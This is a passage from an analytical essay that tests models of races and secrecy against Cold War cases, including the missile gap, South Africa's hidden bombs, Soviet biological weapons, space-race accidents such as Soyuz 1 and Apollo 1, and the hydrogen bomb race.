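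The Air Force concluded that the United States was failing to find the Soviet missiles. The CIA couldn't rule this out, because its U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. In such a closed country, a search that found nothing could mean either that there were few missiles or that they were well hidden, so each agency could largely keep its original belief.

### What the satellites found

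Spying on a secretive rival carried its own risks. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. The incident ended the flights over Soviet territory and helped wreck a summit in Paris two weeks later.

Satellites replaced the planes within months. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and Khrushchev's great missile force hardly existed. Satellite photographs from June and July 1961 showed new launch complexes still under construction.

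In September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), another estimate that the State Department has published, lowered the figure for the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas likely to hold missile sites, and they could now rule out many suspected sites. Their forecast for mid-1963 proved right.

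Even then the Air Force still estimated that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. One of its four reasons was that Soviet foreign policy was aggressive, which it thought indicated a substantial missile force. But Khrushchev was behaving aggressively partly because people believed he had the missiles, so the Air Force was treating a result of his bluff as evidence that the missiles existed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues count 40 American missiles in 1961 against four Soviet ones, and the CIA history confirms the Soviet figure. Bird and Bird think the gap favoured the United States by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. The United States was therefore ahead for much of the missile-gap scare, although it was thought to be behind.

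This undermines the suggestion by Emery-Xu and colleagues that proof of a Soviet lead might have made the Americans hold back. The Soviets had no large lead in deployed missiles. Honest disclosure would have revealed a very weak force, and events after September 1961 give a fair idea of how the Americans would have responded.

### Why the build-up went on

The United States kept building launchers after discovering that the Soviet Union had no lead. The American force levelled off at 1,054 launchers in 1967. The Soviet Union had 38 in mid-1962 and 91 a year later, and a later estimate in the State Department's records gave it 205 to 235 in mid-1964. If fear of a Soviet lead had been the only cause of the American build-up, the discovery should have slowed it sharply.

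Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, gave the best-known defence of the information account in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said he had known in 1961 that the Soviet force was very small, but not how large it would become. The Soviet Union had the industry to expand quickly, so he had insured against the worst plausible case. He conceded that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so many weapons. On this account, satellites corrected only part of the error, because they could show how many launchers the Soviet Union had but not what it intended to do.

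The September 1961 estimate partly supports him. Analysts still thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers within a few years. They also saw a good chance that those leaders had not yet definitely decided on their goals for the period to 1966, in which case there was no decision for a spy to report.

According to the domestic account, the United States hardly needed a thousand launchers to counter the 75 to 125 Soviet ones that the same forecasts expected in 1963, especially as it had many more bombers and was putting missiles on submarines. After the Soviet successes of 1957, it had started or speeded up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and by 1961 these had contractors, bases and supporters in Congress. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the political scientist Desmond Ball attributes the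 size of the final force largely to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force and Congress. The Air Force had wanted far more than a thousand missiles, and McNamara needed a number that it and its supporters would accept.

McNamara was defending his own record in 1967, and it suited him to blame Soviet secrecy. But he also admitted that the force was larger than necessary, and he had little reason to invent that. His insurance argument is plausible for 1961 but gets weaker with each later year, as satellites showed the Soviet force growing fairly slowly. In 1964 he cut the planned number of Minuteman missiles, the main type, from 1,200 to 1,000, so better information may have had some effect. On balance, secrecy seems to explain why the build-up began on such a scale, while domestic interests do more to explain why it changed so little after the correction.

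The correction did not calm the Soviet Union either. In October 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United States was well ahead. The following year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and one common explanation is that he wanted a quick substitute for the long-range missiles he lacked. If so, his secrecy first alarmed the United States and then left him vulnerable when it failed.

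### The explosion at Tyuratam

The deadliest known accident of the missile race happened in the Soviet Union, the side that was actually behind. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was too cumbersome for wide use because it needed enormous support facilities and a supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders decided to build only a few and rush a smaller replacement.

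In October 1960 one of the new missiles exploded at the Tyuratam test range, in what is now Kazakhstan. According to later Russian accounts, engineers were repairing the fully fuelled missile under pressure to launch it quickly. The Soviet press never mentioned the explosion, and Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the area and a three-month halt in testing, but they worked out only gradually what had happened. Parkinson and Potter cite secret sources who spoke of hundreds of dead and injured. Later counts of the dead alone range from under 80 to more than 120.

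Testing resumed in February 1961 at a much faster pace. By mid-September, Soviet crews had launched new types of vehicle 26 times, and only about half of the tests were generally successful.

This looks like the corner-cutting that the race models predict from a laggard. Khrushchev's boasts probably made it worse, because he had claimed a force that only the new missile could give him. But the victims of the explosion were the programme's own engineers and soldiers, whereas a disaster in the models harms everyone.

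There is less evidence for the table's high rating of the *American* risk. The Air Force built bases for missiles it was still testing, which saved time but led to expensive changes later. Otherwise, the build-up mainly shows a government spending more and moving faster, which fits entry risk better than disaster risk.

### South Africa's bombs

Prime Minister John Vorster approved a South African nuclear weapon in 1974, according to the Nuclear Museum. The scientists chose a gun-type bomb like the one that destroyed Hiroshima. This design fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to form a mass large enough for a chain reaction. It needs no plutonium and is about the simplest nuclear weapon there is. A technical study by SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats the South African bombs as gun-type weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly call the first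 one "thermonuclear". A thermonuclear weapon uses a fission bomb to set off a second, fusion stage and is much harder to build, so South Africa was less advanced than they suggest in their table.

Producing the enriched uranium took longest. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* reports that South Africa finished its first full-size device in 1977, before it had enough enriched uranium for it. The scientists planned to test the mechanism that August with a core of depleted uranium, which could not cause a nuclear explosion, and to test a real bomb in 1978. They had already begun preparing two deep shafts at the Vastrap military base in the Kalahari Desert.

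By then the secret was leaking. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, recalled that Soviet officials asked the United States in 1976 for help in stopping the programme. The Soviets allegedly considered bombing the enrichment plant, but the Americans reportedly rejected the idea. In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Carter that South Africa had built a test site in the Kalahari. According to documents released by the National Security Archive, South African leaders then assured the Americans that they had no weapons programme, and Carter made the assurances public.

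South Africa cancelled the test but kept making bombs. The state arms company, Armscor, took over the work and moved it to a plant called Circle, which according to SIPRI was hidden inside a vehicle testing centre west of Pretoria. It had made six bombs and was building a seventh when the government ended the programme. President F. W. de Klerk revealed all this in 1993.

South Africa's secrecy did not fool American intelligence for long, if at all. History News Network notes that a 1977 assessment correctly judged that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it. Another assessment, published by the National Security Archive, found that the country's leaders were "almost certainly" seeking the option to build nuclear weapons. Outsiders lacked proof, however, and did not know how many bombs South Africa had.

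A second possible exposure came on 22 September 1979, when an American Vela satellite recorded a flash over the ocean south of Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since '70s Told* (1990) describes CIA documents attributing it to a South African test. South Africa denied this, and many researchers suspect Israel instead. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Nuclear Arsenal* says the debate is still open but that newer evidence supports the view that the flash was a test.

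### Did secrecy prevent an African race?

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that South Africa's hidden programme avoided a race because its rivals did not know how far behind they were. But newspaper readers had reason to suspect a South African bomb after 1977, and the flash of 1979 added to the suspicion. No neighbour started a weapons programme after either event.

A simpler explanation is that no neighbour could have raced to build a bomb. Angola, Mozambique, Zambia, Botswana and Zimbabwe had no uranium enrichment plants and few nuclear scientists, and Angola and Mozambique were fighting civil wars. South Africa's enemies that could build a bomb, above all the Soviet Union, already had thousands. The table's prediction concerns a capable laggard just behind the leader. South Africa had no such rival, so we can't tell from this case whether one would have stayed calm.

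Secrecy may also have protected South Africa from diplomatic pressure and attack. When its Kalahari test site was exposed in 1977, it had to abandon a test and came under heavy diplomatic pressure. The United Nations imposed a compulsory arms embargo that November, which, according to South African History Online, was triggered by the Kalahari discovery. The government's crackdown on Black opposition groups that autumn was at least as important, although the Security Council also mentioned the nuclear danger. If Gerhardt was right about the Soviet plan, a more visible programme might have provoked an attack. Baliga and Sjöström describe a small power that faces this danger and deters attack by leaving its capability in doubt. Their account fits South Africa better than any race model does.

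South Africa didn't intend to keep its bomb secret forever. Its leaders worried about Soviet-backed and Cuban forces in Angola, and the political scientist Peter Liberman has described a strategy in three stages. The government would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If a serious threat arose, it would privately tell Western governments, hoping they would step in. If they refused, it would announce the bomb or test one. The government never reached the second and third stages, which relied on the news alarming people.

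### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme is better evidence about secrecy, because both sides could have competed and each had beliefs about what the other was hiding.

The United States publicly gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other states in signing a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. Belfield notes that Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat. From about 1973 they expanded their own programme under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the effort eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

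Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed in a secret American programme until December 1991, when he toured former weapons sites in the United States and found no evidence of one. By his account, some Soviet officials still wanted the report on the visit to say that the Americans were making weapons. American deception may also have encouraged the Soviet belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat, has argued that the FBI used double agents to pass Moscow false reports that a secret programme continued. If he is right, the United States helped provoke a Soviet build-up in a field it had abandoned.

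Fear may not have been the only motive. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, promoted weapons work partly to get money for modern genetics, in which the Soviet Union had fallen far behind. His interest in the programme did not depend on what the Americans were doing. Here too, it is hard to separate a mistaken belief from the interests of the people who repeated it.

The Americans behaved differently. They suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but they did not learn how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. In the meantime, they did not restart their own weapons programme. Soviet secrecy was probably one reason for this restraint, but not the only one. The United States had decided that biological weapons added little to its nuclear forces, so it might not have restarted its programme even with full knowledge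 of the Soviet one.

The programme's worst known accident happened in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979. Emery-Xu and colleagues date it to 1982 and say it killed more than 100 people, but the lowest firmly documented toll is 66. In a 1994 study in *Science*, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues identified 77 victims, 11 of whom had survived. Most of the 77 had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The true toll may be higher, because the security police took the hospital records, although two local pathologists had kept some notes and samples.

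Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Alibek, who was not there, heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without a new one. This sounds like an ordinary failure at a badly run plant, and it is hard to say whether belief in an American rival made the workers hurry. But that belief helped keep the plant running, and because of the secrecy, the people downwind got no warning.

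### When the worst assumption wins

A rival that can't see a programme still has to decide whether to prepare for one. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that the other side has a large hidden force. Being unprepared for a real force would cost it *L*, and preparing for an imaginary one would cost it *C*. It does better to prepare when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{L}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

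If *p* is 1 percent, preparing makes sense only when L is more than 99 times C. If it is 20 percent, L only has to be more than four times C. A government can therefore prepare for the worst case without believing it is likely. McNamara's insurance argument has this form, and the British case for extra battleships in the naval scare of 1909 had roughly the same one.

Secrecy keeps a rival calm when it keeps *p* very low, which usually requires hiding the programme's existence. The Soviet Union managed this fairly well with its biological weapons. It could not hide its missile programme, because Sputnik had publicly shown that it could build large rockets, so it hid only how few missiles it had. Once a rival knows that a weapon works, hiding the number leaves *p* high and makes it harder for the rival to discover that its fears are exaggerated. Khrushchev's boasts then raised *p* further.

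The other two terms can matter more than secrecy. For South Africa's neighbours, C was out of reach whatever they believed. For the United States, L was small for biological weapons because the country could threaten a nuclear response, but very large for missiles because analysts thought a big enough Soviet force could destroy most American bombers on the ground.

Openness has the same problem when nobody can check it. The American renunciation of 1969 was genuine, but it did little to lower *p* in Moscow, because Soviet officials thought they would have lied in the same position. The satellites lowered *p* in Washington because the evidence they gathered did not depend on Soviet honesty.

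The formula treats each government as a single careful planner, but groups within a government can have their own reasons to overestimate a rival. In the missile gap, the Air Force chose a high *p* and would have gained from the build-up that followed. Some of the people who overestimated the American biological programme had similar reasons. Secrecy makes such groups' claims hard to disprove. A hidden capability is therefore likely to cause the most alarm where a rival already has a powerful organisation that wants to respond.

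These cases may make secrecy look less effective than it is. Historians can study only the hidden programmes that eventually came to light, so they would probably miss any that stayed secret and provoked nobody.

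## Do close rivals who can see each other cut corners?

The Soviet Union hid how few missiles it had, but it wanted the world to know about its satellites and cosmonauts. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore chose the space race to illustrate their prediction that close rivals who can see each other will give up safety. Both sides took shortcuts in space, some of which killed people. But they did not see each other equally well, and a close rival was seldom the only reason for a shortcut.

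### How close the finishes were

On 29 July 1955 the United States announced that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research project due to start in 1957. Four days later the Soviet Union announced that it would launch one too. A Medley of Potpourri's *Space Race* (2019) treats the Soviet announcement as the start of the race. The Soviet Union reached the early milestones first, but usually by a small margin.

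| Milestone | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 119 days |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 20 February 1962 | 314 days |
| Spacewalk | Soviet Union, 18 March 1965 | United States, 3 June 1965 | 77 days |
| Docking | United States, 16 March 1966 | Soviet Union, 30 October 1967 | 593 days |
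| People in orbit round the Moon | United States, 24 December 1968 | None | – |

Rivals can finish close together despite a large capability gap. Sputnik weighed about 84 kilograms and the first American satellite about 14, because the Soviet Union had a much bigger rocket. A decade later, the United States had the stronger rocket. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) gives the American Saturn V an eventual capacity of 130 tons to low orbit, compared with 75 for the first version of the N1, its Soviet counterpart.

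### Before and after Sputnik

Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower was in no hurry to launch a satellite. Wernher von Braun's Army team had a rocket that could probably have launched one in 1956, but the government chose the Navy's Vanguard project, which had weaker links to weapons. Eisenhower knew that the Soviets were building a satellite, and his advisers had warned him in 1955 that the first one would bring its owner great prestige, but he did not think that coming second would matter much. His view helps explain the low priority, as does the reason Emery-Xu and colleagues give, that the Americans underestimated Soviet progress.

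Eisenhower even had something to gain from Sputnik. The United States was planning spy satellites, and nobody knew whether other countries would accept foreign spacecraft passing overhead. A few days after the launch, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles told him that the Soviets might have done the Americans a good turn by setting a precedent for such flights.

The American public reacted differently. Sputnik gave Americans information about Soviet progress, but it also showed the government how much voters minded losing, which the race models treat as a rise in enmity. Both changes happened in the same week, so we can't tell from the hurry that followed what effect the information would have had by itself.

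The White House had let reporters expect a satellite from Vanguard's next test, the first with all three stages working. On 6 December 1957 the rocket rose about a metre, fell back and exploded in front of the cameras. The American satellite that followed in January was the Army's Explorer 1, although Emery-Xu and colleagues credit it to the revival of Vanguard. The Pentagon had brought von Braun's team back in November, and the team already had suitable rockets in storage. Vanguard did not reach orbit until March.

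In this episode, a laggard that could see its rival spent more and moved faster. The government risked its reputation by publicising an early test, but nobody was hurt, and there is little sign that anyone sacrificed safety to save time.

### Who could see what

The Soviets could follow much of the American programme in the newspapers. President Kennedy announced in May 1961 that Americans would land on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA, the American space agency, published its schedules, so outsiders could see whether it met them. Soviet officials normally announced a flight only once it had reached orbit, and they disguised many failures. In April 1967 the Soviets tested a spacecraft designed to carry people round the Moon, but its upper stage failed to fire a second time. According to the second part of Siddiqi's history, which NASA published, the Soviet news agency announced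 the flight as "Kosmos-154", a name that did not reveal its connection to the Moon.

The Soviets were therefore close to the public-information case. The American public was closer to the private one, and it heard mostly about Soviet successes. People who hear only about a rival's successes will probably think it is further ahead than it is. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues don't include a case in which only one side can see the other.

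American intelligence saw much more than the public did. In *The Moon in the crosshairs*, Day and Siddiqi describe CIA analysts studying satellite film of the Tyuratam test range in the summer of 1963. The analysts followed the construction there of Launch Complex J, a huge site that turned out to be for the N1. The Soviet government formally approved a Moon landing only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. It wanted the landing in 1967 or 1968, to roughly coincide with the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution in November 1967. According to Siddiqi, this anniversary mattered far more to the Soviets than Kennedy's deadline, and American intelligence correctly recognised this.

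By April 1968, American intelligence analysts had updated their estimate and expected no crewed Soviet landing on the Moon before 1971. They thought a crewed Soviet flight around the Moon was possible in late 1968 but more likely in 1969. American leaders thus had good reason to think that they were well ahead in the race to land on the Moon and only slightly ahead in the race to fly around it.

### Three cosmonauts in a one-person spacecraft

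The best evidence that a rival's plans led to a dangerous decision concerns Voskhod 1, which took three cosmonauts into orbit in October 1964. NASA was preparing Gemini, a two-seat spacecraft that could change its orbit and dock with another craft. The Soviet equivalent, Soyuz, was behind schedule. The only spacecraft the Soviets had available was Vostok, which had carried Yuri Gagarin and had one seat.

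Nikolai Kamanin, the Air Force general in charge of training cosmonauts, wrote in his diary on 5 February 1964 that the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had been ordered the day before to fly three people in a Vostok that year. Kamanin wrote that the order was given because Soyuz would not be ready in 1964 and the Americans might pull ahead with Gemini and Apollo, their Moon programme. Western historians had long suspected something similar. Kamanin's private entry is much stronger evidence than an older NASA history, reproduced in Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, which describes the Soviets as "apparently spurred" by the goals of Gemini.

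To fit three men in the capsule, the engineers took out the ejection seat and the spacesuits. Doctors and engineers argued about the suits, but there was no room for three men wearing them. A rocket to pull the crew clear of an exploding launcher was not ready. The official plan described rescue during roughly the first 25 to 44 seconds of the launch as "difficult", but Siddiqi thinks "impossible" would have been more accurate. The engineers had no spare capsule for one test of the landing system, so they took the one from the second Vostok flight out of their museum.

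The engineers also added safeguards. They fitted a second braking engine because the crew would have only about a day's life support and couldn't wait for the spacecraft to fall out of orbit naturally if the first engine failed. They added small rockets to soften the landing.

Konstantin Feoktistov, one of the designers, recalled that he and his colleagues called the idea unsafe and wanted to wait for Soyuz. Korolev persuaded them by promising one of the seats to an engineer. Feoktistov got the seat, and all three men returned safely.

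It is less clear who wanted the flight. Korolev's deputy, Vasily Mishin, said the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, telephoned to order it. Khrushchev's son said it was Korolev's idea and that his father cared little about American plans. Siddiqi finds evidence on both sides and thinks only the records of the Soviet leadership might settle it. If the son was right, Korolev's own wish to be first contributed to the flight at least as much as any fear of losing within the government.

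The next flight has a similar explanation. NASA had been planning spacewalks for Gemini since 1963, and Korolev chose or had to add one to his programme in the weeks after the Voskhod order. Siddiqi infers that the purpose was to stay ahead of the Americans. Aleksei Leonov made the first spacewalk in March 1965, although the uncrewed test flight before it had not been fully successful. His suit swelled in the vacuum, and he had to let out air before he could get back inside.

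Voskhod supports the general prediction that close rivals who can see each other take risks. It doesn't directly support the table, which rates the risk taken by the laggard. In 1964 the Soviet Union was still ahead on most public measures and was protecting a lead it could see shrinking. The shortcut did not help for long, since Siddiqi believes Voskhod set back the Soviet crewed programme by about two years.

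### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the first Apollo spacecraft meant to carry a crew. A fault in the wiring started a fire, which spread quickly because pure oxygen filled the cabin. The hatch opened inwards, so the men could not open it against the rising pressure, and they died within minutes. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as dangerous because the rocket was not fuelled.

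Kennedy set his deadline six weeks after Gagarin's flight, and it kept the whole programme in a hurry. The choices that led to the Apollo 1 fire are harder to connect to the Soviets. NASA had used pure oxygen since its first crewed flights because it made the spacecraft lighter and simpler. Fires in American test chambers had already shown the danger. The official review found poor design, workmanship and quality control. Haste can make any of these worse, but the review did not trace them to news of a Soviet advance. There was little such news, because the Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut for almost two years.

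The race may still have contributed by creating a deadline that stayed in place after the situation behind it had changed. In the models, a leader becomes more careful when it sees its lead grow, but a president who has publicly promised a date can't slow down so easily.

Apollo Explorer reports that in April, after a Soviet cosmonaut had died too, NASA's administrator, James Webb, asked whether the dead might have lived if each side had known more about the other's plans. He did not know that a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, had died in March 1961 in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber. The Soviet Union kept the death secret until 1986. NASA had ignored similar warnings at home, so learning of the fire might not have changed its mind. But a report of the fire would not have revealed who was ahead. Rivals can share some safety information without revealing their capabilities, a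 possibility that the race models leave out.

### The decision to fly Soyuz 1

In March 1967, about six weeks before the Soviets launched Soyuz 1, Kamanin told Polish radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo 1 crew and that the Soviets were in no such hurry.

The Soviets planned to launch two Soyuz spacecraft a day apart, dock them and move two cosmonauts from one to the other. Siddiqi's later account, *Fifty years later* in The Space Review, lists three uncrewed tests before the mission. The first spacecraft went out of control on its way down and was lost. The second launch ended in an explosion that wrecked the pad. Searchers recovered the third spacecraft, which had a hole in its heat shield, from the bottom of a lake.

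Most designers recommended a crewed flight, even though another uncrewed test was the obvious next step. In mid-April, officials heard reports of at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft. The Space Review also quotes Kamanin's diary from the next day, in which he admitted he was not fully confident but saw no strong reason to object.

Vladimir Komarov took off on 23 April. One of his two solar panels failed to open, and flight controllers cancelled the second launch. The next day, his main parachute jammed in its container, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

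At least three senior people had objected to the launch at various stages, but the majority overruled them. None of them had foreseen a problem with the parachute, which had worked in at least four drop tests, so Mishin, by then the chief designer, could argue that pressure from above had nothing to do with the accident. He also had his own reputation to protect. The Space Review concludes that the second spacecraft had the same parachute fault and would almost certainly have killed its crew as well. One more uncrewed flight would probably have exposed the fault even if the engineers had not foreseen it, and only a capsule would have been lost.

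Siddiqi thinks the main reason for the gamble was the American lead. NASA had flown ten crewed Gemini missions while the Soviets flew no crews at all. He also blames a system that discouraged dissent, and the approach of May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution. Smithsonian Magazine adds that a summit of Soviet-bloc leaders was about to meet in Czechoslovakia.

The timing is consistent with either motive. The last uncrewed test failed in February, after the Apollo fire had stopped American flights. Outside analysts expected that halt to last at least a year, so the Soviets had time for another test if they mainly feared falling further behind. They didn't use it, which suggests that the political dates mattered more. But the fire may also have encouraged them to take the risk, because the American lead now looked possible to close. Siddiqi suspects that it gave some Soviet designers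 new hope of winning the race to the Moon. On that reading, the laggard took its worst risk as the visible gap narrowed, which is consistent with the model.

### Apollo 8 and a gamble the Soviets declined

The race to fly round the Moon came closest to the situation described in the table. In December 1966 Mishin presented a plan for the first crewed Soviet flight round the Moon the following June. Every designer at the meeting doubted that they could be ready. According to Kamanin, Mishin replied that two senior officials had dictated the schedule. Officials had earlier favoured launching the crew on a rocket with highly toxic fuel, despite safety concerns. The June date passed without a flight.

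In August 1968 George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending the second crewed Apollo flight to the Moon. The plan was bold because no crew had yet flown on the Saturn V rocket, and two of its engines had shut down early during its last test. The flight would also carry no lunar module, so the astronauts would have no backup engine to bring them home if the main one failed.

Low had a good reason unrelated to the Soviets, since the lunar module was late and waiting for it would have endangered Kennedy's deadline. NASA's leaders also knew from the CIA that the Soviets might soon send cosmonauts round the Moon. In September an uncrewed Soviet craft, Zond 5, flew round the Moon and returned to Earth with two live tortoises. Participants have disagreed about how much the Soviet program influenced the decision. The documented delay to the lunar module would probably have been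 enough on its own, and the claim that fear of the Soviets was decisive is largely a later inference.

NASA fixed the faults in the Saturn V, tested the repairs on the ground and waited until the first crewed Apollo flight had gone well in October before making its final decision to send Apollo 8 to the Moon. Apollo 8 entered lunar orbit on Christmas Eve, but one success can't show how large the risk was.

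More surprisingly, Soviet officials responded to a failed test by keeping their cosmonauts on the ground and letting the Americans fly round the Moon first. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* describes how close the Soviets came to sending a cosmonaut before them. By November they knew when Apollo 8 would fly, and they had a spacecraft that had already made the trip. That month another uncrewed test, Zond 6, lost its cabin pressure on the way home and crashed when its parachute failed.

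The Soviet Union was close behind the United States, could see its timetable and had a last chance to overtake it, but held back. This is the best evidence in the space race against the prediction that close rivals who can see each other cut corners. Komarov's death had probably made Soviet officials more cautious. If so, a recent disaster can outweigh the pressure of a close race, at least for a while.

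### The N1 launches

The N1 rocket was meant to take cosmonauts to the Moon's surface. Its first stage had thirty engines, and its builders never fired the complete stage on the ground before launching it. Siddiqi reports that engineers ran 57 ground tests of a smaller predecessor to these engines in the first eleven months of 1962, and only eight were completely successful.

The first N1 failed in February 1969. On 3 July, 17 days before the American Moon landing, a loose piece of metal entered an oxygen pump on the second N1. One engine exploded, the control system shut down the others, and the fully fuelled rocket fell back onto its pad. The rocket carried no crew, and nobody died.

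Skipping the ground test saved both time and money. The time saved makes it look like a shortcut taken under pressure, but the programme was also badly short of money. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the United States spent over 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966. With that funding, NASA could afford to fire its stages on the ground. In their model every competitor must trade safety for speed, but in practice a rich competitor can sometimes pay for both.

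Rivalry inside the Soviet Union did further damage. The decree of August 1964 gave the landing to Korolev and the flight round the Moon to a competing designer, Vladimir Chelomey, so two expensive programmes drew on the same limited budget. Two more N1s failed in 1971 and 1972, after the Americans had already landed, so the race can't have been the only cause of the rocket's problems.

### What the "high" rating can mean

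In a note, Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was probably less risky overall than many others. This is consistent with their rating, because a laggard can behave recklessly with a technology that can't do much harm. But the rating can support only limited conclusions, because a disaster in their model harms everyone, whereas Voskhod 1 endangered its three passengers and Soyuz 1 killed one cosmonaut.

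The note cites the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as evidence that space races are dangerous. But Challenger broke apart in 1986, seventeen years after the Moon landing, when no rival was close to overtaking NASA. The accident shows that spaceflight is dangerous and that an agency can take fatal shortcuts without a race.

The explanation for the rating relies on the American response to Sputnik, where there is little evidence that safety suffered. Soyuz 1 would be a better example of a reckless laggard. Even then, "high" describes the risk that the Soviet programme accepted for its own crews, and it is not evidence that the space race put the rest of the world in much danger.

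### The hydrogen bomb

The race for the hydrogen bomb had many of the same features, and it did endanger bystanders. In early September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. The Soviet Union had said nothing about the test, but the Americans chose to make it public, and President Truman announced it on 23 September.

Some scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which would use fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. In October the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Nobody yet knew how to make such a bomb work, and the effort would use up reactor capacity needed for atomic bombs. The panel also feared a weapon with no upper limit on its power. The majority thought America's large stock of atomic bombs would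 be a sufficient answer if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb anyway.

Truman overruled the panel on 31 January 1950, after his advisers told him that the Soviets could probably build a hydrogen bomb too. Neither side knew much about the other's work. The American fear was justified, because a Soviet team that included Andrei Sakharov had been studying hydrogen bombs since 1948. Sakharov later wrote that Soviet leaders would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, a former weapons-laboratory director, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could still have waited safely, because its atomic bombs would have protected it while it caught up. Both could be right, since American restraint might have failed to stop the Soviets without putting the United States in much more danger.

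Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the first hydrogen bomb tests as an example of states openly demonstrating their capabilities, but the tests were misleading. On 1 November 1952 the Americans exploded a device with the power of about 10 million tons of TNT, but it was the size of a small building and no aircraft could have carried it. On 12 August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry. It had about 4 percent of the American device's power, and its different design could not be made much more powerful. To newspaper readers, the Soviets appeared to be nine months behind, but they did not test a bomb that worked on the American principle until November 1955, three years after the American test. American scientists learned something of the difference between the designs by analysing the fallout.

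Shortly before their 1953 test, the Soviet scientists realised that fallout could reach nearby villages. By Sakharov's account, they could either drop the bomb from an aircraft, which would reduce the fallout but delay the test by at least six months, or move tens of thousands of people. They chose the evacuation, which required trucks and disrupted people's lives but gave them some protection without delaying the test.

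The Americans did worse on 1 March 1954 with Castle Bravo, the test that far exceeded its predicted power because of the error about lithium. Fallout covered the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik in the Marshall Islands, and many of the islanders later developed thyroid disease. It also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September. The Americans had evacuated Rongelap before their 1946 tests, but in 1954 they did not do so until two days after the explosion.

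The mistake about lithium explains the size of the explosion, and it could have happened in a slow programme too. The commanders made a separate decision to go ahead after forecasters warned during the night that the winds were becoming less favourable. They could probably have waited, since bad weather delayed several later tests in the same series. The expense of keeping thousands of people and many ships ready may have encouraged them to proceed, but there is no good evidence that a deadline set by competition with the Soviet Union did. The race explains why the United States was testing such a bomb at all, which is a matter of entry risk, but miscalculation and poor judgement about fallout explain most of the harm.

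A clearer sign of haste came early in 1954, when the United States put a few hydrogen bombs into its stockpile for emergency use before testing their designs at full scale. It was far enough ahead to test them first, but its leaders knew the Soviet Union had tested a "hydrogen bomb" the previous August and could not be sure how long the American lead would last.

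## Do states that know they are far behind hold back?

In the hydrogen bomb race, each side had reason to think the other was close, but most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers in weapons technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues predict that a laggard that knows it is far behind will take little risk, and they use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their example. But some laggards raced even though they could see an enormous gap, beginning with the Soviet Union in August 1945.

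### The treaty's bargain and its inspections

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then and nine have them now, although Stafford and Trager cite an estimate that about 40 could build them.

The treaty came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They share peaceful nuclear technology in return for the other members' restraint, and they promise to work towards disarmament. Many members without nuclear weapons thought the bargain unfair. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, Argentines called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". More than 190 countries have still joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

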